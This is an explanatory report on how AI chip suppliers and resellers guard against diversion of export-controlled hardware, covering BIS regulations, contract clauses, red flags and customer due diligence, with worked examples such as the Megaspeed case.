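# How chip suppliers police their customers against the diversion of export-controlled AI hardware

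## How advanced chips reach buyers and what the law asks of the seller

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors, many of them designed in the United States by Nvidia and AMD. US law bars the sale of the most capable ones to China and some other countries without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology. Controlled hardware sometimes still reaches a destination, user or use that the US government has not authorised, usually after a lawful first sale. This is called diversion. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of BIS, cites an indictment of three people over an alleged multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

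BIS cannot follow every chip after delivery, and it relies heavily on the companies that sell chips to watch their own customers. Private enforcement here means this policing by suppliers, though lawyers more often use the phrase for lawsuits in which private parties enforce a statute, as when a company sues a rival under antitrust law. A supplier that turns down a suspicious order is using its ordinary freedom to choose its customers. It does so partly because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules BIS administers, can hold it responsible for what it knows about them.

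The controls date from October 2022. A year later BIS changed how it measured chips and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop purchases through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that Nvidia called "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it began to consider licences for certain chips to China case by case instead of refusing them. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS replaced the rule with licence requirements for several more countries and controls on renting out computing power.

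### From designer to data centre

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them. It sells others to server builders such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which install the chips in complete machines and sell those to the final user or a distributor. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), there are only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with end customers. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread across the world.

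On the longest of these routes, Nvidia sells a chip to a server builder, and the finished server then passes through a distributor and a reseller to the company that is supposed to install it. The ordinary paperwork for each of these four sales identifies only the next buyer, so Nvidia's paperwork identifies only the server builder. If the final buyer rents out computing power, only that company knows whose work the chip is doing. Nvidia can learn more if it writes a reporting duty into its contracts or notes who asks for technical support, but the answers come from firms that earn money when the sale goes through.

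Someone who wants to divert servers can therefore do so through one small reseller, deceived or willing, without deceiving Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald think it is unfeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail through this network, and they would limit document checks largely to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

### What the controls cover

BIS gives each controlled product a classification code. The codes that matter most for AI are 3A090, for chips above set performance limits, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Related codes ending in ".z" cover products that contain such a chip but that BIS classifies under another heading. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives servers under 5A992.z as an example. Products under any of these codes are called advanced computing items.

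The EAR cover foreign-made goods, including chips, that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, and some that are the direct product of US technology or software. There are more than a dozen of these foreign direct product rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). They can apply to a chip that has never entered the United States, which is how US law covers processors that a Taiwanese foundry makes for an American designer.

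Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a licence. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, so one can occur even if the server stays in its rack.

Whether a sale or shipment needs a licence depends on where the item is going and who will have it. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, in 2025 a server builder could sell machines without a licence to an independent trading firm in Malaysia, which was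 then outside the 40, if nothing about the buyer or its plans was suspicious. The trader would have needed a licence to ship the machines on to Shenzhen, which is a reexport, or to sell them to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, which is an in-country transfer. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* tells foreign buyers that a US-origin item remains subject to the EAR however many times it changes hands.

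BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, so a Chinese company could apparently rent abroad the chips it could not buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant policy shift away from that advice.

### When a seller "knows"

Some export rules apply whatever the seller believed. A company that ships a controlled server to China without a licence breaks the law even if it misread the classification. The same is true of an unlicensed sale to a party on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply. In diversion cases, the first seller has usually made a lawful sale and somebody else broke the rules afterwards, so the first seller's liability depends mainly on what it knew. The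 broadest provision, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to sell, finance, transport, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended.

The EAR's definition of "knowledge" is broader than the ordinary meaning. It includes substantial certainty and "awareness of a high probability", as the law firm MassPoint quotes in its advice to banks. BIS may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts.

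BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance explains how a seller should act on this definition. The seller first looks for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden user, use or destination. If it sees none, it may generally take the customer's word and has no duty to verify it. But if a reseller orders 200 servers, declines the usual installation service and lists a freight forwarder as the final destination, the seller has to find out who will use the servers, where and for what, because refusing installation and naming a forwarder are both on BIS's list of red flags. If the reseller names a data centre and the details prove accurate, the sale can go ahead. If suspicion remains, the seller should drop the order, or submit the facts to BIS and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge", and any liability that follows.

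BIS does not specify how much a seller must inquire into a red flag, only that the seller must be able to explain or justify it. Morgan Lewis warns data-centre companies that many judgments about red flags will turn out wrong, and that a customer's signed statement cannot by itself outweigh other signs of a violation.

BIS tells sellers not to avoid this work by "self-blinding," or cutting off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. A firm may not, for example, instruct sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods will end up. Such a policy gives no protection and usually counts as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so a company cannot safely leave awkward facts with junior staff.

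A seller can obey the ban on self-blinding and still be ignorant, because the ban protects only the normal flow of information, and a designer at the top of a long sales chain may normally receive very little. BIS has made ignorance harder to claim for advanced chips. Its list of red flags includes orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and it mentions advanced computing items among the goods for which a seller would typically have this information. On that reading, a distributor's order for AI servers with no named user is a red flag even if nothing else about it is suspicious.

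The "high probability" wording has been in the regulations since 1996, but according to Morgan Lewis, BIS first based a corporate penalty on it in July 2025. The case concerned exports to China by Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) puts the combined total for the company's guilty plea and BIS settlement at $140 million. The case did not involve AI servers, but the same definition applies to companies that sell them.

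BIS (2004) proposed to lower the threshold for a seller's "knowledge" from "high probability" to "more likely than not" and to give sellers a safe harbour in exchange. The definition never changed. A seller that has made every check BIS recommends has good evidence of its good faith but no guarantee against liability.

In a criminal case, knowledge in this extended sense is not enough, and prosecutors must show that the accused acted wilfully. An individual who is convicted faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness. It can also deny a company the right to export or receive US goods, which might cost a server builder far more than a fine.

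### Liability after the resale

According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them. The text of the regulations leaves slightly more doubt. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* lists causing or aiding someone else's violation as a violation in itself, and that clause does not mention knowledge. A cautious supplier therefore has some reason not to treat ignorance as a complete defence.

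A designer that sold servers in good faith and learns a year later that they are in China does not become guilty over the original sale. But from then on, General Prohibition 10 bars it from repairing, upgrading or otherwise servicing them without authorisation. If it made statements to BIS about the transaction, for instance in a licence application, it must also correct them in writing as soon as it learns that a material fact has changed.

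The reseller is liable even if it is a foreign company with no office in the United States. BIS can fine it without help from another government. An arrest is harder because the Justice Department must first obtain an indictment and then extradition, and investigators may need the host country's cooperation to see the reseller's records. American law therefore applies most directly to a company that American officials may struggle to reach, while the companies they can reach easily can often truthfully say they did not know about the diversion. Policing by suppliers matters because it can give these companies information that creates a legal duty to act.

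### Duties, advice and choice

Much of what suppliers do about diversion is not legally required. The EAR require a seller to get a licence where one applies, to stop when it has knowledge of a violation, to keep the required records and to tell BIS the truth. The legal status of BIS's customer guidance is less clear, because BIS writes there of a "duty" to check out red flags but also states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". The guidance matters in practice because of how the EAR define knowledge. If a seller does not check out red flags, BIS may infer awareness from that omission.

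The May 2025 guidance on AI chips is closer to advice. BIS added red flags and checks specific to the AI chip trade, recommended detailed customer certifications and described visits to the data centre as a best practice. It also invited companies that already collect certificates to consider whether to add its suggestions. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) nonetheless warned that BIS could treat a failure to update internal policies as an aggravating factor in a later case.

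Other measures are voluntary unless a licence or an order requires them. These include installing software that reports a chip's location and dropping a customer on a suspicion too weak to count as knowledge. Telling BIS about somebody else's violation is also generally voluntary. Under the EAR, a person who learns of one "may" notify the agency, and the rules expressly exclude this from the mandatory reporting requirements. A designer that finds its servers in China therefore does not have to report them unless it has an earlier statement to correct, but it is not allowed to repair them.

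The November 2026 rule turned some of the advice about data centres into obligations. Under that rule, a seller shipping without a licence must tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted rental needs BIS's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### What BIS can do itself

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026 to police all the exports BIS controls, including AI chips. Only 25 of its officers were stationed abroad. In its budget request for 2026, BIS (2025) reported an average of 26 cases per agent, with another 19 leads waiting, and said this was far above the load at comparable agencies.

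The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement unit would receive $301 million of that, enough for 669 positions and 65 officers overseas. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its spending bills on 12 November, and its summary of *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* shows $414.2 million for BIS. A committee bill does not itself provide funding, and BIS has received less than it requested before, getting $235 million for 2026 after asking for $303 million.

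Even the full budget request would probably leave BIS dependent on sellers. Kessler said the enforcement unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger", but the budget he was defending would only slightly more than double its staff. It is unclear how many people the work needs, because BIS had no long-term workforce plan when the GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined it in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald expect a shortfall even at $450 million, and conclude that the most workable near-term checks are those that private companies carry out alongside BIS. They would give part of the job to independent auditors, but BIS has no system for accrediting them, so for now most of the checking falls to the sellers.

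## Contract terms that bind buyers and resellers

Sellers check on their customers partly through contracts. A contract can require a buyer to tell its supplier who will use the servers, to open its records and to accept an inspection. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) give a seller no such rights over its customer.

Many of the contracts are private. Nvidia supplies its standard terms with the order acknowledgement unless the customer has its own agreement, according to a notice in Nvidia's product documentation. Dell publishes terms for resellers and end customers in many countries, but its *Online Terms Table* (2026) refers distributors to their signed agreements. The published terms are those an ordinary buyer accepts, but a large buyer of AI servers may have accepted stricter terms or negotiated looser ones. GZERO Media reported in December 2026 that Nvidia requires buyers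 of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to undergo in-person inspections.

### The promise to obey export law

The most common clause is a promise to follow US export law. Supermicro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), which predate the AI chip controls, contain one of the simpler versions. Buyer and seller each promise to use or transfer the products only in compliance with export law, and each must sign export documents if the other asks. The terms include no limit on resale, no audit right and no duty to bind later buyers.

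The buyer already had to obey the law, so such a promise mainly makes an illegal export a breach of contract as well. Supermicro could then sue for damages, but it might struggle to show a loss, because the buyer has paid for the servers. The harm to Supermicro would come later, as a fine or lost business. The same terms exclude indirect damages, including lost profits, and cap each side's liability at the price of the goods.

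Dell puts more of the risk on the buyer. Dell's *Reseller Terms of Sale* (2024) for India make the reseller solely responsible for obtaining licences. The reseller must also indemnify Dell (cover its costs) if a third party brings a claim over the reseller's violation of export law. The indemnity extends to alleged violations and to false statements about whether a sale needs a licence. Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* (2024) for Malaysia impose a similar indemnity on end customers. Neither document specifies whether a BIS fine counts as a third party's claim. The indemnity also protects Dell only as far as the buyer can pay, and many resellers are small.

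### Limits on resale and relocation

A contract that bans resale goes further than the law, which often lets a buyer resell a server within the same country without a licence. Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) for its online marketplace allow purchases for personal or business use but not for resale, though these are not its data-centre contracts. Nvidia can cancel a payment if the buyer breaks the terms or fails to cooperate in an investigation.

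Dell's *Reseller Terms of Sale (China)* (2024), which cover Dell's general product range, are stricter. Unless Dell approves otherwise, the reseller may sell only to end users in mainland China and may not sell to other resellers or hold stock for future sales. The reseller's purchase orders must give the end user's name and address. This tells Dell before delivery who is supposed to receive each machine, though a dishonest reseller can name a false user.

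Dell's published terms do less to keep a server where the buyer first installed it. A Malaysian customer with a support contract must tell Dell before moving equipment to another site, and Dell may then end the support or charge more. Under the China reseller terms, Dell owes no warranty service on equipment moved from its installation site without Dell's consent. These clauses seem designed to control the cost of servicing. They do not let Dell recover the server, and a smuggler who does not plan to request repairs loses little by ignoring them.

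### End-user certificates

An end-user certificate is a signed statement in which the buyer says who the final user is, what the hardware will be used for and where it will be installed. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS suggests that the buyer also give its line of business, its role in the sale, where its ultimate parent is headquartered and, if it plans to resell, the next customer. BIS also suggests a separate statement from the data centre confirming that the end user may operate there and that the site has the infrastructure to run the servers.

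A seller's own form can require much less information. The *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026) of xByte Technologies, a Florida reseller of Nvidia chips, commits the customer not to send the products to China, directly or indirectly, and not to put them to military use. But the form has blanks only for the customer's name and address and the signer's details. Unless xByte asks separately, a customer could complete the form truthfully without revealing the installation site, the final user or a Chinese parent company that would make a licence necessary.

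If a customer breaks its promise, xByte Technologies may refuse or stop shipments. The form provides no remedy for products the customer already has. The customer makes its promises only to xByte, so the form creates no contract between the customer and Nvidia.

BIS suggests a further statement in which compute rental providers attest that they are not giving access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This wording covers only training, so a provider could sign it honestly while a Chinese company used the same chips to run a finished model. The red flags in the same guidance are broader and include a provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, whatever those users do with the chips. The suggested statement also describes only the provider's customers at the time of signing,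 and the provider can take on new ones later. The notice that sellers must now give data centres under the November 2026 rule deals with such changes.

These statements don't stop a buyer who is willing to lie. In a case prosecutors announced in November 2025, four people allegedly bought chips through a Florida front company called Janford Realtor. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, they allegedly faked contracts showing that the chips were going to users in Malaysia and Thailand. A certificate helps against this kind of fraud only if the seller checks it against evidence the buyer did not supply.

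### Passing the duties down the chain

Under the EAR, even a foreign data centre that only hosts other companies' servers may be liable for what its tenants keep there, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). But a contract normally binds only the companies that agreed to it, so Nvidia usually cannot enforce a customer's promise to a reseller not to export a server.

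Suppliers try to bind later buyers with flow-down clauses, which require a buyer to impose the same duties on its own customers. The export clause in AMD's *Legal information* (2025) requires the customer to impose terms "at least as restrictive" on anyone it sells to. BIS similarly recommends that the customer attest that it will comply with the EAR and pass the requirements on to later buyers. Ingram Micro, in its *Trade Compliance and Export Requirements*, asks customers to tell their own buyers that the products may be controlled and may need authorisation. This is weaker because a warning does not create a contractual duty for the next buyer.

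Some resellers pass the terms on. boxxe's *Dell Trade Compliance Terms* require the reseller's customers to screen the end users of Dell products against US lists of restricted parties. But even if every seller in the chain passes the terms on, each buyer answers mainly to its own seller. AMD, for example, can act against a direct customer that failed to impose the required terms, but the flow-down clause does not by itself let AMD act against the company that bought from that customer.

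Dell's India terms make Dell a third-party beneficiary of the reseller's contract with the end user. The reseller must have the end user acknowledge that Dell may enforce the contract directly. Whether a court would allow this depends on the law that governs the contract. By contrast, Dell's terms for customers in Malaysia exclude third-party beneficiaries. If a Malaysian customer diverted a Dell server containing Nvidia chips, Dell could sue under those terms but Nvidia could not.

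### Records, audits and termination

Dell's India terms also contain the most detailed audit clause among these published documents. A reseller must keep records of the sale, delivery and end use of Dell products for 10 years. Dell can demand these records and audit the reseller on site, with reasonable access to its staff, customers and customer agreements. Refusing to cooperate is a material breach. Dell pays for the audit unless it finds a discrepancy of 5 per cent or more in what the reseller disclosed.

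Dell may enter the reseller's premises and other places that hold the relevant records. It could use this right to compare invoices and delivery notes with the end users named in the orders. The clause does not clearly allow Dell to enter an end user's data centre and count the servers. In Malaysia, customers that buy support must give Dell on-site and remote access to the products as the work requires, so an engineer might notice that a machine is missing. But that access is for servicing, and a customer without a support contract does not have to give it.

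Other suppliers ask for information without claiming a right to visit. xByte Technologies can request invoices, shipping documents and end-use statements, and its customers must promptly report any possible violation they learn of. Under Gigabyte's *Giga-byte Group Export Control Policy*, customers agree to answer requests for information connected with the sale and shipment. Morrison Foerster advises infrastructure suppliers and data-centre operators to add, "to the extent feasible", audit rights, grounds for suspension and termination, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks.

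A supplier can usually act on a breach faster by stopping supply than by suing. Dell may terminate an Indian reseller's agreement immediately if the reseller has breached the export terms or if Dell, in its sole judgment, believes the reseller is involved in illegal activity. For most other material breaches, the reseller has 30 days to fix the breach. Nvidia can also withdraw partner benefits. The public terms of its partner network let Nvidia revoke a member's licence to use its logos. Members of its separate cloud programme have more to lose because they get priority access to new technology.

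### One server and its contracts

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to Dell, which builds them into a server and sells it to a distributor in India. The distributor sells the server to a reseller, which sells it to a data centre in Mumbai. The distributor uses terms like Ingram Micro's, and the reseller has accepted Dell's India terms and passed on the clauses those terms require.

| Relationship | Export promise | Who can enforce it |
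|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Dell | Dell's promise, in a private agreement | Nvidia |
| Dell and the distributor | The distributor's promise, in a signed private agreement | Dell |
| Distributor and reseller | The reseller promises the distributor to resell lawfully, and separately accepts Dell's terms | The distributor and Dell, each under its own contract |
| Reseller and data centre | The data centre accepts export terms no less restrictive than Dell's | The reseller, and Dell as third-party beneficiary |
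| Nvidia and data centre | None, because neither sold anything to the other | Nobody |

If the data centre sends the server to Shenzhen, the reseller and Dell both have a claim against it. Nvidia, which designed the chips, has no sales contract with the data centre, but it can press Dell to act, or it can refuse to supply the data centre in future. If the reseller never passed on Dell's terms, Dell's claim is against the reseller. If the data centre was a shell company that has since closed, nobody is likely to recover anything from it.

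Nvidia may still have a contract with the data centre for software or support. Its enterprise software licence (Nvidia, 2026) requires customers to cooperate in investigating any of their own users who may be breaking the licence. Under Nvidia's AI Product Agreement, customers must report known or suspected misuse to the company in writing, and Nvidia may require cloud providers to join a partner programme. Nvidia's *Enterprise Professional Services Terms and Conditions* (2026) also create a direct relationship with customers who bought support through a reseller.

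These agreements give Nvidia someone to question and allow it to withdraw a service. But the investigation and reporting clauses cover the use of Nvidia's software, so they are a poor substitute for a promise about where the server will stay. A buyer who plans to divert a server also has good reason not to order support for it.

### What a contract adds to the law

A signed promise can help prosecutors prove that a buyer acted wilfully, because a buyer who signed a form naming China as a forbidden destination will find it hard to plead ignorance. The form can also support the seller's claim of good faith, provided that nothing else about the sale looked wrong. BIS considers a customer's refusal to sign a possible red flag.

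Information that a seller gains through its contract can also count against the seller. If a customer reports that servers have gone to China, as xByte's form requires, the seller may then have "knowledge", which would bar it from servicing them without authorisation. Suppliers can avoid this problem by not asking for reports, so they have less incentive to write strong reporting clauses. The May 2025 guidance does not address whether a supplier is self-blinding if it has an audit right but never uses it.

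A contract can also let a supplier stop a shipment before its suspicion amounts to "knowledge". A seller can generally turn down a new order at that stage, but if it has already accepted one, it may owe the buyer damages for not delivering. xByte Technologies avoids much of that risk by reserving the right to stop a shipment when there is "reason to believe a violation could happen".

The right to inspect probably adds the most to a seller's powers, since a seller otherwise has no legal right to enter its customer's building. Nvidia's reported inspection requirement is more useful for detecting diversion than Dell's audit of reseller records, because inspectors can look for the servers in the data centre. Its value depends on how well they do the inspection.

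There is little sign that suppliers enforce these clauses in court. GZERO Media counts roughly six US smuggling cases, all of which the Justice Department brought, and mentions no supplier that sued a customer for breaching an export clause. It also reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singaporean member of its cloud partner programme, on an internal no-sell list in June 2025 after the Commerce Department raised questions about a possible export violation, but it mentions neither a suit nor a formal termination for breach. Suppliers may have ended other contracts privately. They also have a reason to avoid court, where a customer could demand evidence of what the supplier knew and when.

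## Checking the buyer before a sale

Before shipping, a seller can test a buyer's signed statements by checking them against company registers, lists of restricted parties, electricity contracts and the data centre where the servers are supposed to go. BIS's guidance of 13 May 2025 lists eleven red flags and seven due-diligence actions for AI chips. These add to the general red flags in BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*.

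### The red flags for AI chips

The table groups the eleven flags by what they can help a seller detect. The numbers are BIS's own.

| What the seller is trying to detect | BIS's red flags |
|---|---|
| A buyer that entered the trade because of the export controls | 1. The customer never received advanced chips before October 2022. 2. It did receive some, but far more since then. |
| A front company | 3. The customer gives a home address and no other place of use, and orders more chips than a private person would need. 4. It has little or no online presence, or the English and non-English versions of its website differ in suspicious ways. 8. The end user's address is a law office, virtual office, shipping company or similar, not premises of its own. |
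| A hidden destination or a restricted owner | 5. The delivery or installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. 6. The listed recipient is a business such as a freight forwarder or mail centre, which would not normally need many AI chips. 7. The customer's address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted-party list. 9. The purchaser is in a country for which the sale needs a licence. |
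| A site that cannot run the servers | 10. The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. |
| Restricted users who rent the chips remotely | 11. A compute rental provider does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. |

October 2022 matters because the controls began then. A company that showed no interest in these chips until Chinese firms lost access to them may be buying for a Chinese firm. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and demand for AI chips rose almost everywhere. Read literally, flags 1 and 2 cover every customer except those that bought advanced chips before the controls and have not bought many more since. They help a supplier decide whom to examine first, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular buyer is honest.

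BIS intends the seven actions for new customers and for compute rental providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, a list made up mostly of US allies and partners. In three of the actions, the seller checks when the buyer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. In two more, the seller requests an end-user certificate and warns the buyer that the goods are controlled, though the warning gives the seller no information about the buyer.

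The remaining two actions are to ask the data centre for the written statement that BIS suggests alongside the end-user certificate, and to assess whether the site could run more than 10 megawatts of servers. BIS wants extra scrutiny at or above that size because such a site could give companies from China and other restricted countries enough chips to train AI models.

### From the business licence to the customer list

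A check usually starts with the company's legal name, registration number, address and website. BIS suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business licence. The seller can compare it with the public register and search the restricted-party lists for the company, its owners and its directors. It should also search for the address, since a listed company can easily register a new name and stay in the same office.

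Even a telephone call can help a supplier check a buyer. When the news agency AFP rang the number on the website of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company on Nvidia's no-sell list, the person who answered did not know the company and said it was a residential line, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*. The listed number could be a clerical mistake, but a seller ought to ask about it before shipping billions of dollars' worth of servers.

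A seller can next check when the buyer was incorporated. According to Morrison Foerster, prosecutors charged the operators of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, in August 2025 with exporting AI chips to China. The defendants had formed the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips. An older date doesn't rule out a problem, because a buyer can take over or rename an existing company. Megaspeed has existed since 2015 but was called 7Road International until March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. A seller that checked only the year of incorporation would have missed both the change of name and the sudden growth.

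The seller then traces ownership up to the ultimate parent, because whether a sale needs a licence can depend on where that parent is headquartered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this licence requirement dates from 2023 and still applied after the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Some sellers may have thought it had lapsed, until BIS clarified the point on 31 May 2026.

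The customer's line of business is easier to check. BIS's general guidance gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Janford Realtor, the Florida front company in the November 2025 case, was a similarly implausible buyer of AI chips. But Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low" in effectiveness, because a moderately well-funded smuggler can set up or buy a company in a suitable trade. Compute rental is the most suitable, since a rental company can justify ordering almost any number of chips.

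The installation address should be where the servers will run. The ALX defendants allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients, and the money came from companies in China and Hong Kong that were not due to receive anything. A seller can catch both by comparing the shipping documents with the payment records, and it can also send someone to visit the address. New York Times reporters followed addresses linked to Megaspeed to a data centre and a shopping centre in Malaysia, a deserted office in Singapore and a run-down shop outside Kuala Lumpur, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*.

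Power and cooling are harder to fake than documents. A data centre needs a grid connection, and the electricity company knows how large that connection is. Morrison Foerster advise data-centre suppliers and operators to confirm independently that power, cooling and floor space can support the deployment the customer describes. Some of ALX's buyers allegedly had no infrastructure that could have used the chips.

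If the buyer rents out computing power, the check has to cover the buyer's customers too. National Law Review reports that since November 2026, BIS has expected sellers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers.

### A worked example: 1,000 servers for a new rental company

Suppose a Malaysian compute rental company, founded in 2023, orders 1,000 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. It plans to install them in a Johor data centre with a 5-megawatt electricity supply. The company's parent is a holding company in a jurisdiction that does not publish shareholders' names. The buyer is willing to sign an end-user certificate but says its customers' names are confidential.

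If a buyer orders 1,000 servers that each draw 10 kilowatts at full load, the servers need 10 megawatts. If cooling and other equipment add 30 per cent, the total rises to 13 megawatts, or 13 kilowatts per server. A site with a 5-megawatt supply can therefore run about 384 of the servers, leaving 616 without power. The buyer may have a second site or be waiting for a larger grid connection, or it may intend to send the surplus to China.

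| What the seller finds | Red flag | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not exist before 2023 | No advanced chips before October 2022 | Audited accounts, proof of who is financing the order, and managers with a record in the business |
| The parent's owners are unknown | Headquarters of the ultimate parent not established | Certified register extracts for every company up to the ultimate parent, and evidence of where that parent is run from |
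| The site can power only 384 servers | Data centre lacks the infrastructure | A grid contract for 13 megawatts, a second site that the seller can verify, or a smaller order |
| The buyer will not discuss its customers | Provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | The customer list and the buyer's own screening records, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |

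The seller should not accept the buyer's signature alone as proof of any of these points. If the buyer says that more power is coming next year, the seller could deliver 384 servers now and hold the rest until the electricity company confirms the connection. The delay would do little harm to an honest buyer, since it could not switch on the other machines anyway.

The declared site is below the 10-megawatt threshold for extra scrutiny, but a site that could run the whole order would meet it. A small site suggests that servers may be moved elsewhere, while at a large one Chinese companies might rent the servers without moving them. The seller therefore still needs the customer list after the grid contract shows how much power the site has.

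The 10-megawatt threshold is a poor guide to how much rental matters under the new rule. Since November 2026 a seller has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so the order of 1,000 servers comes to about 127 million, more than ten times the limit. Chinese customers would pass the limit by renting 95 of those servers. On the assumptions above, 95 servers need about 1.2 megawatts with cooling, so a seller that looked closely only at sites above 10 megawatts could miss a great deal of restricted rental. A customer list covering nine-tenths of the servers would not help much either, because the remaining tenth could be enough to pass the limit.

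In 2025, satisfactory answers would have let the seller ship this order without a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The seller would now have to put those answers in a licence application. If the parent turned out to be American, the seller could ship without a licence but would have to report the sale to BIS.

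### Mapping ownership from company filings

The holding company in the example is the hardest of the four problems because the buyer controls most of the evidence. An analyst starts with the buyer's entry in the company register and notes its shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the analyst gets that company's entry too, and continues up the chain until only individuals or a final parent remain. The analyst also records directors, company secretaries and addresses, which can connect two companies that have no shareholder in common. BIS's general red flags include a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List.

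An analyst could learn enough about Megaspeed from public records to have good reason to ask who was behind its owner. Another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed, Khaleej Times reports. Swiftdata was set up only in October 2023, and the two companies have the same two officers. One became a director of Swiftdata at the end of that month and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. The other is the secretary of both companies and has the same address as Swiftdata.

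Share registers do not necessarily show who funds a company. Nvidia told The New York Times in October 2025 that a company headquartered outside China owned and operated Megaspeed and that it had no Chinese shareholders. CNN later found Singapore records indicating that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had provided funding, according to Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips*. The amount is unknown, as is whether Alibaba received a stake or any control. If the money was a loan, Nvidia's statement about shareholders could be correct but omit an important connection. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and no charges against it are public.

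A broader ownership rule may soon make this work routine for exporters of all kinds. BIS's Affiliates Rule, which it has suspended until 10 January 2027, would extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties together own 50 per cent or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent. A seller that searched only for the buyer's name would find nothing, because the buyer itself would not be listed. The rule is based on ownership, not control, so a listed company that held 40 per cent and appointed most of the board would not bring the buyer under it, though a careful seller would still want to know about that stake.

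Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS require enhanced know-your-customer checks, their name for this kind of research, in high-risk cases. They say exporters now mostly collect documents and general company information, and sometimes compare these against the local register. Under their proposal, sellers would also collect the full corporate structure, the names of directors and leading shareholders, and the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the company) with the percentage each holds. Because the work is slow, sellers could use commercial platforms such as WireScreen that search filings automatically. The seller would then attest to BIS that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags.

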